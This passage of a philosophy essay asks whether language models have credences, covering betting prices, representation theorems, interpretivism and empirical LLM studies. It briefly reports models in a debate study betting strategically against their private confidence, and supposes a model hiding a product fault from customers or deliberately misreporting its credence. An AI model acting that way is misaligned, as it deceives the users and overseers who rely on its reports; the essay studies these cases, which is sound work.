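Another objection is that credence, defined as a betting price, does little to explain why people bet as they do. This applies even to a bettor who has no loyalties or scruples and values every extra cent equally. We would naturally explain Clara's willingness to pay 65 cents for the ticket by saying that she thinks rain is 70 per cent likely, so the ticket is worth 70 cents to her. But if her credence is nothing more than her willingness to pay up to 70 cents, this means only that she would pay 65 cents because she would pay up to 70.

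The defender can reply that dispositions do explain a little, as when a glass breaks because it is fragile. But Clara's credence explains why she cancels a picnic and why she feels gloomy, which a disposition to buy tickets does not. Rabinowicz and Eriksson mention a nervous learner who passes his driving test because confidence in his skill calms him down. They also note that a defender can say that betting dispositions depend on beliefs without being identical to them. This restores the natural order of explanation, in which beliefs explain betting dispositions, but it gives up the claim that credences are prices.

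### When the offer changes the opinion

Clara is 90 per cent sure that she will fall asleep before midnight, but betting on it might keep her awake. She would therefore pay much less than 90 cents for a ticket that pays one dollar if she falls asleep in time, even though she is 90 per cent confident when there is no bet. Rabinowicz and Eriksson, who take the example from Alan Hájek, call this the interference problem. Ramsey had compared it to measuring an electric field by introducing a charge, which changes the field.

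Suppose Clara thinks it 20 per cent likely that she will go swimming tomorrow. If someone offers her a ticket for $50 that pays $100 if she swims, she can buy it, go swimming and make $50. If the ticket costs 50 cents and pays $1, she may not bother. The ratio of price to prize is the same, but her decision depends on the size of the profit, so she has no single betting price for her own swimming.

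An offer can also carry information. If a meteorologist offers to sell Clara a ticket on rain, she may suspect that he expects a dry day, and her credence may fall from .7 to .6. If he offers to buy one from her, her credence may rise to .8. She would then have no single price at which she would both buy from him and sell to him.

Darren Bradley and Hannes Leitgeb reply that in cases like the meteorologist's, the price still matches the credence Clara has after hearing the offer. Rabinowicz and Eriksson accept this but object that the bet was supposed to reveal the credence she had before the offer. Bradley and Leitgeb themselves describe a case where even the later credence differs from the price. Someone offers you a bet on a fair coin, and you know that if it lands heads, all the money involved will be counterfeit. Your credence in heads stays at one half, but you won't pay half the prize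 for a ticket on heads.

What guides a bettor is therefore a more complicated credence than the one we wanted to know, as *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief* (2013), the longer version of the paper, explains. A bet on A is acceptable if its ratio of price to prize is no higher than

P(A would be true if I bet on it | I have the opportunity to bet on it)

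This equals P(A) when the opportunity carries no information about A and the bet has no effect on A. Otherwise the two can differ.

One response is that betting dispositions can be real even if they disappear whenever someone tests them. Philosophers call such dispositions finkish. For example, a wire may be disposed to conduct electricity even though a circuit-breaker would cut off the current as soon as a conductor touched the wire. Rabinowicz and Eriksson find this response attractive but doubt that a disposition can exist if it is blocked so systematically. They add that the definition loses its point if the behaviour meant to make credences observable so often fails to appear.

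They also think the problem weakens Jeffrey's view, because an offer can in principle carry information about any proposition, so betting, unlike a thermometer, has no safe range. This seems too pessimistic. Interference does refute the definition of credence as a betting price, but careful design can often protect the measurement. If an experimenter draws the price at random and tells Clara so, the price gives her no reason to revise her opinion about rain, and her bet won't affect the weather. The method would still fail for the proposition that nobody will offer her a bet today, but few propositions are like that.

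### What a model would need

A language model has credences in de Finetti's sense only if it has something at stake, would buy and sell a given bet at the same price, and has these dispositions to trade even when nobody offers it a bet. The last condition is the easiest to meet because a model's weights are fixed after training, so there are facts about how it would respond to a bet that nobody has offered.

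A researcher could test a language model's betting prices by offering fresh copies of it a ticket that pays one dollar if a claim is true, at every price from 1 to 99 cents. The researcher would ask other copies to sell the ticket, then repeat the test with different wordings and prizes. Since a model's replies are partly random, its buying price would be the price at which it agrees to buy in half the runs. If its buying price is 55 cents and it won't sell below 80, it has no fair price and therefore, on the strict definition, no credence in the claim.

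This method could work even when post-training has pushed the probability of "Yes" close to 1, because the prices at which the model stops buying could still distinguish a credence of .6 from one of .95. It also avoids having to weigh "probably" against "yes".

Interference is a more serious worry for a model than for Clara, because every word of an offer enters the computation that produces the reply. A prompt about tickets and odds may resemble a textbook exercise and lead to a different estimate from a plain question about rain. Researchers can limit some interference in a way they can't with people, by asking for a probability in one conversation and a decision in another. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on medical diagnosis that did this so that the stated number couldn't influence the choice. The wording of an offer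 can still affect the estimate behind a bet, though, because the copy that makes the bet has to read the offer.

The hardest condition to meet is that something must be at stake. A prompt that begins "You have $100" doesn't give the model any money. People also answer questions about imaginary bets, but we know that they want money, and that desire can inform their answers. Yamin and colleagues consider it a strong assumption that a model has any particular preferences, and they say that credible incentives are difficult to give a model in a simulation. They therefore test whether its choices fit its stated probabilities without assuming what it wants.

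*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models could often state their uncertainty accurately but acted as if mistakes hardly mattered, even under severe penalties. This behaviour alone doesn't show whether the penalties described in the prompt meant nothing to the models, or whether the models cared about their scores but couldn't turn probabilities into sensible decisions.

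### Scores in training as stakes

Unlike an imaginary payoff, a training reward affects how the model will answer later, because the training algorithm uses it to adjust the model's weights. If developers based the reward on a suitable scoring rule, a formula that compares a stated probability with what turns out to be true, the model might have something like a real bet on each proposition.

The best-known example is the quadratic score. Suppose a model reports probability q for a proposition and receives 1 − (1 − q)² if the proposition is true and 1 − q² if it is false. If the probability that it is true is p, the expected score is

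p[1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p)[1 − q²] = 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is zero when q equals p. If p is .7, reporting .7 gives an expected score of .79. Reporting .5 or .9 lowers it to .75, and reporting 1 lowers it to .70. So an agent that wants the highest expected score should report its credence.

Some scores, however, would train the model to exaggerate. Suppose it received q for a true proposition and 1 − q for a false one. If p were .7, an honest report of .7 would average .58, while a report of 1 would average .70.

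The quadratic score is closely related to de Finetti's tickets. Suppose tiny tickets on a proposition are for sale at every price from 0 to 1, and reporting q means buying all those that cost less than q. With the right size of ticket, the profit differs from the quadratic score only by an amount that the report can't affect. Reporting .7 is therefore like setting 70 cents as the highest price one will pay. There is no bookie in this setup, so what a bookie knows isn't a concern.

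It is less clear whether these are stakes for the model. The proof above concerns an agent that wants a high score, but training can make a model's reports more accurate even if the model doesn't want anything. Similarly, natural selection favours squirrels that store enough food for the winter, whether or not they want descendants. The copy of the model that gives an answer also doesn't receive anything it can spend or enjoy. A defender of the betting account could adopt a weaker definition, on which a system has a stake if the outcome shapes its later behaviour. But on that definition the squirrel's species is also betting on the winter, and few people would infer that the species has a credence about snow.

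When Clara decides what to report, p is her own credence, but in training the best report depends on how often propositions of a given kind turn out to be true. Suppose a model has a credence of .9 in each claim of a certain class, of which only 70 per cent are true. Clara would report .9 in that position, whereas training with the quadratic score would push the model's reports towards .7. Training might lower the model's credence, or it might change only its reports, so that the model continues to act as if the claims were 90 per cent likely. Both changes would earn the same score, so to tell them apart we would have to see how the model chooses when its report is not being scored.

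Pre-training already uses a scoring rule with the same property, the logarithmic score, which rewards a model according to the probability it gave to the actual next token. If training rewards count as stakes, a pre-trained model has something like betting prices. But its bets are on which words come next in a text, and only indirectly on the facts.

### Bets against stated confidence

So far, researchers have mostly described payoffs to models rather than trained models on them. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) gave seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, an imaginary $100 to bet at stated odds. The researchers began with a fair coin to check that the models understood the task. The market probability of heads was either .25 or .75, and the prompt told the model to maximise either money or the logarithm of money. At a market probability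 of .25, a bettor maximising money should put all $100 on heads, while one maximising its logarithm should bet about $33. GPT-4o and both Gemini models bet exactly the right amount every time. Only Gemma, a small open model, ever chose the wrong side.

The researchers then used questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that opened after the models' training data ended. They measured each model's stated confidence and its answer probabilities. Separately, they showed the model the market's probability and asked it to bet in line with its beliefs. No model chose the side favoured by its measured confidence more than 79 per cent of the time in any condition, and the GPT models often chose the wrong side in a majority of cases. With logarithmic preferences, most models' bets were on average further from the best bet than a bet of zero would have been.

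Part of this gap may be interference. A model that gives a probability of .60 and is then shown a market probability of .40 has new evidence about what other forecasters think, and it may reasonably lower its own estimate. If it fully adopted the market's probability, neither side of the bet would have a positive expected profit, and its choice would be arbitrary. That could explain many mismatches, but not why a model would bet against its original estimate more than half the time.

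The simple mistake of always betting on the outcome it thinks more likely could produce such a tendency in a model. If the model's confidence in an event is .60 and the market price implies .75, the profitable bet is against the event, because a ticket that pays one dollar if the event doesn't happen costs 25 cents and is worth 40 cents by the model's own estimate. A model making this mistake would bet on the event instead. The coin test couldn't reveal the mistake, because neither side of a fair coin is more likely, and a model that always bought the cheaper ticket would choose the right side every time.

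Pal and colleagues also tested choices that don't involve gambling. In one experiment, models answered trivia questions and could use a search tool, which the prompt described as reliable, if they were unsure. Most models searched somewhat more often when their confidence was low, but the link was only moderate, and for some combinations of model and measure it was close to zero. In a third experiment, a user told the model that its answer was wrong, and the researchers recorded whether it changed its answer. Overall, sampling frequency fitted the models' behaviour best, with an average consistency of .614 on a scale from −1 to 1, against .472 for token probabilities and .361 for stated confidence. The comparison is uneven, though, because they used sampling only in the third experiment and only with open models.

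Bets can also be strategic. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), models debated each other and gave their confidence of winning each round, in some debates as public bets. When a model's private reasoning contained a number, that number disagreed with the public bet in 20.4 per cent of cases, the highest rate in any version of the experiment. Some models wrote that they were betting strategically. De Finetti's worry that people might hide their opinions from a bookie seems to apply to models too, although a model's written reasoning is an imperfect guide to what it will do.

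If credences are betting prices, a model's bets show what its credences are. The mismatches in these experiments would then show that stated confidence and token probabilities are poor guides to a model's credences, rather than that models don't act on their credences. Pal and colleagues found some stability in the bets, since each model's choices of side under the two sets of preferences correlated at around .9. But they offered each question at only one market probability, and finding a price requires varying the odds on the same question to see where the model switches sides. Smolin and Wilder did vary the odds, and found that weaker models often needed a higher degree of belief to act when the choice was presented as a bet, an effect largely absent in the strongest models. The weaker models' betting prices would therefore understate their confidence, as with Ramsey's reluctant bettors.

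## Credence derived from preferences: the representation theorems

Ramsey's 1926 theory addresses the faults of betting by measuring what a person wants together with what she believes. It derives both from her preferences among gambles, whose prizes can be anything she cares about. Later writers developed the idea into representation theorems, which prove that if a person's preferences obey certain axioms, we can describe her as having a probability for every proposition and a utility for every outcome, a number that measures how much she wants it. On the account of credence built on these theorems, her credences are those probabilities.

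### Ramsey's method

Clara has $100 and values each doubling of her wealth equally. She therefore has no single betting price for rain, even though her credence in it is .7. Ramsey's method can recover that credence from her preferences.

Ramsey's method begins with what he called an ethically neutral proposition, one whose truth doesn't matter to Clara in itself, such as that a certain coin will land heads. Suppose Clara would rather end up with $100 than with $25, but doesn't mind whether she gets the $100 on heads and the $25 on tails or the other way round. If she thought one side more likely, she would want the $100 on that side. Her credence in heads must therefore be one half, and we can infer this without knowing how much she values money.

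Next, we use the coin to build a utility scale. We can give $25 a utility of 0 and $100 a utility of 10, since the zero and the unit are arbitrary, as on a thermometer. Clara is indifferent between having $50 and tossing the coin for $25 or $100, so $50 has a utility of 5. She is also indifferent between about $71 and a toss for $50 or $100, so $71 has a utility of 7.5. With further tosses, we can measure utilities as finely as we like, and we find that $66 has a utility of about 7.

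We can now measure her credence in rain. Clara is indifferent between $66 for certain and a gamble that leaves her with $100 if it rains and $25 if it doesn't. If she values a gamble at its expected utility, the average of its utilities weighted by her credences, then

7 = cr(rain) × 10 + (1 − cr(rain)) × 0

and her credence is .7. The general formula, for a gamble that yields a better outcome b if p is true and a worse outcome w if p is false, is

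cr(p) = (u(m) − u(w)) / (u(b) − u(w))

where m is the outcome she likes exactly as much as the gamble. The same calculation in dollars would give 41/75, or about .55, because money is an uneven measure of what Clara wants.

Ramsey required this ratio to be the same whichever outcomes we use, and he showed that credences measured this way obey the probability axioms. He also assumed that people choose by expected utility, which he regarded as a roughly true psychological theory. His method's conclusions about credence depend on that assumption.

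### Savage's theorem

The American statistician Leonard Savage published the most influential representation theorem in 1954. His theorem concerns preferences among acts, where an act assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. Leaving the umbrella at home, for example, leads to a soaking if it rains and an unburdened walk if it doesn't. In words, his main axioms are:

- Preferences are complete and transitive. Given any two acts, the person prefers one or is indifferent, and if she prefers f to g and g to h, she prefers f to h.
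- If two acts have the same outcomes whenever an event fails to occur, her preference between them doesn't depend on what those shared outcomes are. This is the sure-thing principle.
- She ranks outcomes in the same order whichever event they depend on.
- If she would rather stake one prize on rain than on heads, she would rather stake any other prize on rain too.
- She isn't indifferent between all outcomes.
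- If she prefers one act to another, we can divide the states into finitely many events so improbable that changing what either act yields in any one of them wouldn't reverse her preference.

A further technical axiom deals with acts that have infinitely many possible outcomes. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) states that if a person's preferences satisfy the axioms, there is a unique probability function, and a utility function unique except for the choice of zero and unit, such that the person always prefers the act with the higher expected utility.

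Savage derives the number from comparisons between bets. If Clara would rather stake a prize on rain than on heads, he counts her as more confident of rain. Ten tosses of a fair coin have 1,024 possible sequences. If she prefers betting on rain to betting on a set of 716 sequences, but prefers betting on a set of 717 to betting on rain, her credence in rain is between .699 and .701. More tosses would narrow the range, which is why the last axiom in the list requires ever smaller events.

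The theorem assigns no credences to someone who violates its axioms. In an example Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, yet would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference implies that red is more probable than black and the second implies the reverse, so no probability function fits both. The two pairs of bets differ only in what happens if the ball is yellow, so the choices violate the sure-thing principle. Ellsberg thought a fully rational person could make these choices.

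The theorem also requires a vast number of preferences. With only 3 states and 4 outcomes, there are 4³ = 64 acts and 2,016 pairs of acts. With 10 states and the same outcomes, there are over a million acts and about 550 billion pairs. Savage's axioms require infinitely many states, because no finite set of states can be divided into events as small as we like. Nobody has considered more than a tiny fraction of these comparisons, so most of the preferences would have to be dispositions. Some of the acts are also impossible, because any assignment of outcomes to states counts as an act, including one that gives Clara a sunny picnic if it rains all day.

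### The Jeffrey-Bolker theory

Richard Jeffrey's theory, for which the mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied the representation theorem in the 1960s, does without impossible acts. Jeffrey took preferences to hold between propositions. Clara prefers p to q if she would rather p were true than q, and acts, states and outcomes are all propositions. The desirability of a proposition is an average over the ways in which it could be true. For any A and B that exclude each other,

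des(A or B) = [P(A) × des(A) + P(B) × des(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

The theory also allows an act to affect the probability of a state, as when Clara is more likely to swim because she has bet that she will.

The drawback is that preferences no longer determine a unique probability function. Suppose rain has a probability of .7 and a desirability of −3, and dry weather a probability of .3 and a desirability of 7, so that the average is 0. If every proposition has a desirability above −10, we can multiply the probability of each proposition A by 1 + des(A)/10 and divide its desirability by the same factor. Rain then has a probability of .49 and dry weather .51, with desirabilities of about −4.3 and 4.1. The ranking of propositions stays the same, and the averaging rule still holds. Clara's preferences therefore fit both someone who thinks rain is more likely than dry weather and someone who thinks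 it is less likely.

The probabilities are unique only if desirabilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit. Defenders of the theory, such as James Joyce, have suggested adding the person's judgments about which propositions are more probable. That restores uniqueness, but then her credences no longer come from her preferences alone.

### From "can be represented as" to "has"

Savage's probability function is unique only among descriptions of the form he chose. In 2000 the philosopher Lyle Zynda constructed a rival description for anyone who satisfies the axioms, with degrees of belief that run from 1 to 10:

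b(p) = 9 × P(p) + 1

If Clara's probabilities for rain and no rain are .7 and .3, her degrees of belief on Zynda's scale are 7.3 and 3.7. These add up to 11, but a certainty gets 10, so they violate the addition rule even if we allow for the different maximum. We can still predict her choices by using a different decision rule, which subtracts 1 from each degree of belief before using it to weight a utility. Both descriptions fit her preferences perfectly, so we can't infer from her preferences that her degrees of belief are probabilities.

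One can reply that 7.3 and .7 describe the same state in different units, just as 68 degrees Fahrenheit is the same temperature as 20 degrees Celsius. This seems right, and it preserves the claim that Clara has a definite degree of belief in rain, but it doesn't rescue the argument for probabilism, because the numbers obey the addition rule only on the scale we chose. A defender could stipulate that credences are the numbers by which we multiply utilities to predict choices, but would then need some reason to think that those numbers are what we ordinarily mean by degrees of belief.

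Another rival description involves more than a change of units. Expected utility depends only on the products of probabilities and utilities, and .8 × 10 equals .4 × 20. Suppose Savage's theorem assigns rain a probability of .8 and dry weather .2. We can halve the first to .4 and triple the second to .6 if we also double every utility in rain and divide every utility in dry weather by three. Each act keeps the same expected utility, so the person's preferences fit both descriptions. But she expects rain under the first description, while under the second she expects dry weather and cares much more about what happens to her if it rains.

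Savage's theorem excludes the second description by requiring an outcome to have the same utility in every state. His axioms don't justify this requirement, because they imply only that she ranks outcomes in the same order in every state, which is also true in the second description. The assumption is sometimes false, since $100 may be worth more to someone who is ill than to someone who is healthy. If she pays a high price for a ticket that yields $100 when she is ill, she may expect to fall ill, or she may only expect to need the money if she does.

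Savage's defender could treat "$100 while ill" and "$100 while healthy" as different outcomes, each with a fixed utility. But the theorem relies on acts that yield the same outcome in every state, and an agent can't receive "$100 while ill" in a state where she is healthy. The defender must therefore either keep these impossible acts or give up the constant outcomes that the uniqueness proof depends on.

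Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg objected in 2011 that the theorems are a poor foundation even apart from the problem of rival descriptions. Psychologists have found that people's preferences systematically violate the axioms, so if credences are by definition the probabilities that a theorem assigns, most people have none. The definition would also make the advice to maximise expected utility pointless, because anyone who had credences would already be following it.

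One reply to them is to attribute to a person the probabilities and utilities that most closely fit her preferences. This allows people who make mistakes to have credences, and it leads towards David Lewis's view that credences belong to the best interpretation of a person's behaviour. But closeness of fit can't exclude the rescaled description, because it fits exactly as well as the original.

Ramsey's view provides a better reply. If people choose roughly by expected utility, then their credences and utilities cause their choices, and we can use their preferences to measure both. Other evidence could then help to decide between the two descriptions. For example, a dry day should surprise someone whose credence in rain is .8, but not someone who merely cares a lot about rain. This reply explains why the theorems are useful, but it treats preferences as evidence of credences, so it abandons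 the claim that credences are only a convenient summary of preferences.

### Whether language models have the right preferences

If a language model's preferences came close to satisfying the axioms, a theorem could in principle assign it credences without relying on its token probabilities or stated confidence. The best-known evidence comes from *Utility Engineering*, in which Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes drawn from a set of 500, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid that devastates the Earth. The prompt asked which state of the world the model would prefer and told it to answer only "A" or "B". The researchers usually asked each question ten times and swapped the order of the options.

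They then looked for a utility function that would explain the choices. Since a model sometimes changes its answer, they gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², and assumed that

P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ converts the standardised difference into a probability using the normal distribution. If x and y have averages of 2 and 1 and variances of one half, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time. The fitted utilities predicted choices more accurately for larger models.

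Ramsey measured distances in utility with gambles, whereas this scale places one outcome far above another if the model very consistently chooses it over the other. The two methods can give different results. For example, a person would choose $11 over $10 every time, though the difference hardly matters to her.

There is good evidence that language models' preferences are transitive. Mazeika and colleagues sampled sets of three outcomes and estimated how often a model preferred x to y, y to z and z to x. The largest models did so less than 1 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for choices made by coin toss. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, with outcomes concerning religion, animals, countries and policy. The models again passed checks for transitivity, and the fitted utilities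 correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of choices not used in the fitting.

Completeness is harder to test, because a prompt that allows only "A" or "B" produces a choice whether or not the model has a preference. Mazeika and colleagues used decisiveness as a proxy and found that larger models chose more consistently when the order of the options was reversed. GPT-4o still answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car, although it chose the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. The researchers interpret answering "A" in both orders as a way of expressing indifference, and treating it as an even split improved the fit of the utilities.

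The model may be indifferent between the two, or it may have no settled way of comparing them. A small improvement to one option would help to tell which. Someone who is indifferent between $3,000 and a car should prefer $3,050 to the car, while someone who can't compare them may remain undecided at $3,050 and even at $4,000. The sums in the model's example are too far apart to distinguish the two cases.

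*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) uses "completeness" in a different sense from Savage's. Its completeness index is the probability that a model's answer is one of the options on the menu. A model that always answered "A" or "B" would score perfectly, even if it chose between them at random. The index measures whether a model answers the question, which is necessary for the test but isn't what Savage's axiom requires.

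Mazeika and colleagues also tested expected utility. They first used gambles with stated probabilities, such as a 50 per cent chance of $100 and otherwise nothing, and compared each gamble's utility with the average utility of its prizes. The gap was smaller in more capable models. This shows that a model can use a probability stated in the prompt, but gives no information about the model's own credences.

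Mazeika and colleagues then turned to uncertain events without stated probabilities and found a similar trend. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028 was roughly the average of the utilities of particular Democrats winning, weighted by their chances. This is close to Jeffrey's rule for the desirability of "A or B", which one could use in reverse to find a credence. Suppose only two Democrats could win, with utilities of 5 and 1, and that a Democratic victory has a utility of 3.8. Then the model's credence in the first candidate, given that a Democrat wins, would be (3.8 − 1)/(5 − 1), or .7. Mazeika and colleagues report how well the utilities fit the averages, not credences obtained this way. Any such credences would also have the Jeffrey-Bolker theory's problem with uniqueness.

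### Changes of wording, order and context

A representation theorem applies to one set of preferences, so a model whose preferences changed with every prompt would have no credences of this kind, or a different set for each prompt. Mazeika and colleagues tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in seven languages and with typing errors, different option labels and rephrased questions. The utilities remained highly correlated, and they changed little even when the question came after long passages of unrelated software code.

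A change in the task had a larger effect. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same choices in a neutral prompt and as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. When the models compared 15 countries on traits such as culture and life expectancy, the country's position differed significantly between at least two contexts for 76.7 per cent of country-trait pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context, and the small Llama-3.1-8B was the least.

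The researchers also measured utilities for 50 outcomes. The broad order of different kinds of outcome stayed the same across contexts, but the rates at which a model would exchange one outcome for another changed by a median factor of 2.47. This matters for Ramsey's method, which uses the distances between utilities as well as their order. Suppose the middle outcome has a utility of 7 in a neutral prompt but 5 in a school essay. If we used the neutral scale to interpret a choice made in the essay, we could get a credence of .7 where the essay's scale would give .5.

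A model might not be expressing its own preferences here, just as someone who writes a school essay isn't expressing hers. That would explain the changes without any change in what the model prefers. But then it's unclear why the neutral prompt should reveal the model's own preferences, since a question about kayaks and asteroids is also just text to continue. Trhlik and colleagues accordingly describe a family of preferences that depend on context. A related proposal is that one model mixes several rankings even within a single context. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) infers such rankings from repeated choices and reports that several predict a model's preferences better than one.

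In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether the preferences change sensibly when an option gets better. They took 100 outcomes of the kind Mazeika and colleagues had used, and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They paired each version with 30 unrelated outcomes and ran 20 trials per pair. If a model chooses version 4 over an unrelated outcome half the time, it should choose version 5 over that same outcome at least half the time.

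On average, only 59.5 per cent of the seven-version sequences showed no drop from one version to the next in how often the model chose the outcome. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with 80.1 per cent when it reasoned first. When the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they chose the better one 97.3 per cent of the time, so the failures didn't come from misunderstanding the versions.

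This result looks much worse than a cycle rate below 1 per cent, partly because the test is harder. Three outcomes drawn at random are often far apart in value, whereas neighbouring versions in a sequence are close together, and an error at any of the six steps can spoil the sequence. If each step had the same independent chance of failing, a rate of about 8 per cent would produce the average result. Rising curves also fitted the results closely. The models therefore seem to have a fairly stable rough ranking, with frequent errors in the details.

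Ajayi and colleagues found no clear benefit from scale. Reasoning before answering raised GPT-5.4's score from 41.3 to 58.6 per cent, but GPT-5.4-mini scored 74.3 per cent with reasoning, and GLM-4.5 did worse with reasoning than without. The rough ranking may be enough for an approximate utility function, but precise credences would require reliable comparisons between gambles that are close in value, and these models make most of their errors on such comparisons.

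### Credences from choices alone

Most tests of expected utility on language models use the axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s, which concern gambles with given probabilities. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), for example, lists completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. These axioms let us derive utilities from choices, but we can't derive credences because the probabilities are part of the question.

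To derive an agent's credences from its choices, a researcher would have to infer its probabilities and utilities together. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, used simulated choices to test whether a statistical analysis can do this, assuming that an agent is more likely to choose an act the higher its expected utility. The analysis could recover how closely the choices followed expected utility. But with a realistic number of choices, the probabilities and utilities remained very uncertain, because a change in one could compensate for a change in the other. Adding gambles with known probabilities should eventually fix the utilities, but it narrowed the estimates by less than 1 per cent. Helzner also ran the analysis on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but to compare how closely their choices followed expected utility, not to determine what they believed.

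Other studies avoid the difficulty by starting with a stated probability. Yamin and colleagues asked whether a model's stated probability of a disease could be the credence behind its diagnoses, whatever its utilities were. This requires the model's choices to shift in a consistent direction as the stated probability rises, and the stated probability to contain all the relevant information the model uses. Suppose a model states a probability of 30 per cent for each of 100 patients and diagnoses the disease in 40 of them. If those 40 have the disease more often than the other 60, the model must be using information that the stated probability leaves out.

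All 16 combinations of model and medical dataset failed this second test, although the stated probability often left out little. On the first test, 9 combinations clearly passed and one clearly failed. Yamin and colleagues also proved a representation theorem. If a model passes both tests, it behaves the same as some nearly rational agent whose credence is the stated probability. They acknowledge that a model that deliberately misreported its credence might pass too.

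Smolin and Wilder inferred a single number for each case from a model's replies, but they also used the stated probability to set the scale. Without it, their main analysis would determine the credence less precisely, because it allows each decision its own threshold and its own sensitivity to the odds. One could square the odds behind every credence, turning .7 into about .84, and adjust the thresholds and sensitivities so that the predicted decisions stayed the same. Some of their prompts specified payoffs that imply a particular threshold. A researcher could use those prompts to set the scale instead, assuming the model follows the payoffs correctly.

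*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews 2026) recommends a more direct method, which uses theorems that apply to a finite set of choices, since Savage's theorem concerns every conceivable act. Federico Echenique and Kota Saito proved one such theorem in 2015 for an agent who divides a budget among tickets that each pay a dollar in a different state. It gives a condition that the purchases meet exactly when they could be explained by some probability function and some utility function on which extra money never becomes more valuable as the agent gets richer.

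Suppose a model has $60 to spend on tickets for rain and tickets for dry weather. When rain tickets cost 60 cents and dry tickets cost 40 cents, it buys 80 rain tickets and 30 dry ones. When the prices swap, it buys 60 of each. It therefore buys more rain tickets and fewer dry ones when rain tickets are the more expensive kind, and no probabilities and utilities of the permitted kind can explain these choices.

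If the purchases do satisfy the condition, they can also reveal a credence. Clara would spend 70 per cent of her budget on rain tickets whatever the prices. With rain tickets at 60 cents and dry ones at 40, she would buy 70 rain tickets and 45 dry ones. At 80 and 20 cents, she would buy about 52 and 90. Buying more rain tickets at the first prices shows that her credence in rain is at least .6, and buying more dry ones at the second shows that it is at most .8. We can infer this without knowing exactly how she values money, but we have to assume that she values it equally in rain and in dry weather, so the rescaling problem remains.

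Economists have run tests of this kind on people. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) found in *Ever since Ellsberg* that people's choices were as consistent with expected utility when the probabilities were unknown as when they were known, though individuals varied considerably. Andrews reports that such tests "appear not to exist" for language models. None of the language model studies described here derived a credence from choices alone.

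Several of Savage's axioms also remain largely untested on models. Andrews cites work by Tak and colleagues that found aversion to unknown probabilities, which is the pattern in Ellsberg's example and counts against the sure-thing principle. The studies described above don't check whether a model still prefers to bet on the same event when the prize changes, as Savage's definition of greater confidence requires. No finite experiment could test the axiom about ever smaller events.

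Andrews also proposes training models to satisfy the axioms by penalising them in proportion to their violations. A model that incurred no penalty would make choices that fit some probability function, but many functions might fit, and the training wouldn't favour accurate ones. Both the tests and the training would keep the model in one role, such as weather forecaster, because it isn't clear that its answers in different roles ought to agree. A credence derived from those answers would belong to the model in that role. The results of Trhlik and colleagues suggest that the model might have quite different preferences in another role, so a researcher would have to repeat the measurements there before attributing the credence to the model as a whole.

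## Credence as the best interpretation of behaviour

Savage's theorem assigns no credences to a person who violates even one of his axioms, and most people violate some. Interpretivism can still assign them credences, because it holds that an agent has the beliefs and desires that best make sense of its behaviour as a whole. Clara can make a few odd choices and still have a credence of .7 in rain, if that credence explains most of her other behaviour.

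### Solving for Karl

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including what happens inside his body, but nothing about his mind. We have to work out from these facts what he believes, what he wants and what his words mean. Lewis uses this case to ask how the physical facts determine the mental ones, not how we get to know people in practice.

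He answers that a correct interpretation must fit the platitudes of common sense about how beliefs, desires, evidence and behaviour normally go together. He organises these into six principles, two of which matter most for credences. One is the rationalization principle, that we should represent Karl as a rational agent whose beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does. In terms of decision theory, the credences and utilities we attribute to Karl should give whatever he does the highest expected utility of the options he had.

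Under the principle of charity, we should represent Karl as believing what he ought to believe and wanting what he ought to want. Lewis prefers a version of the principle that allows for differences in evidence over a cruder one that gives Karl our own opinions wherever possible. On Lewis's version, some single method of learning from experience should lead roughly to our opinions from our evidence and roughly to Karl's from his. If Karl has read only a misprinted forecast, we must therefore attribute the resulting mistake to him.

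The other four principles concern Karl's language. One is that his beliefs should normally show in what he says, unless he has a reason to deceive. Hofweber and colleagues similarly propose reading a model's credence from its tendency to say "yes", but Lewis doesn't treat speech as better evidence than other behaviour. On the method he favours, we first infer Karl's attitudes from his evidence and all his behaviour, including speech. This helps with the model that denies a product fault to customers but gives repair instructions that work around it. We can attribute to the model a high credence that the fault exists and an aim of hiding it from customers, without knowing in advance whether the model lies.

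Charity also helps us choose between interpretations that fit a person's preferences equally well. The same choices can fit someone who thinks rain is .8 likely and someone who thinks it is .4 likely but cares more about what happens to her if it rains. Charity favours the first description if she has just read a reliable forecast that gives an 80 per cent chance of rain, but it favours neither if she has little evidence either way.

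Interpretivism loosens the demand for perfect preferences because Lewis requires an interpretation to conform to the principles only "more or less". In Ellsberg's example, where 30 of the 90 balls are red, an interpreter can attribute a credence of one third in red to people whose choices fit no probability function. These people know the number of red balls, most of their other choices fit that credence, and a dislike of unknown odds would explain the exception.

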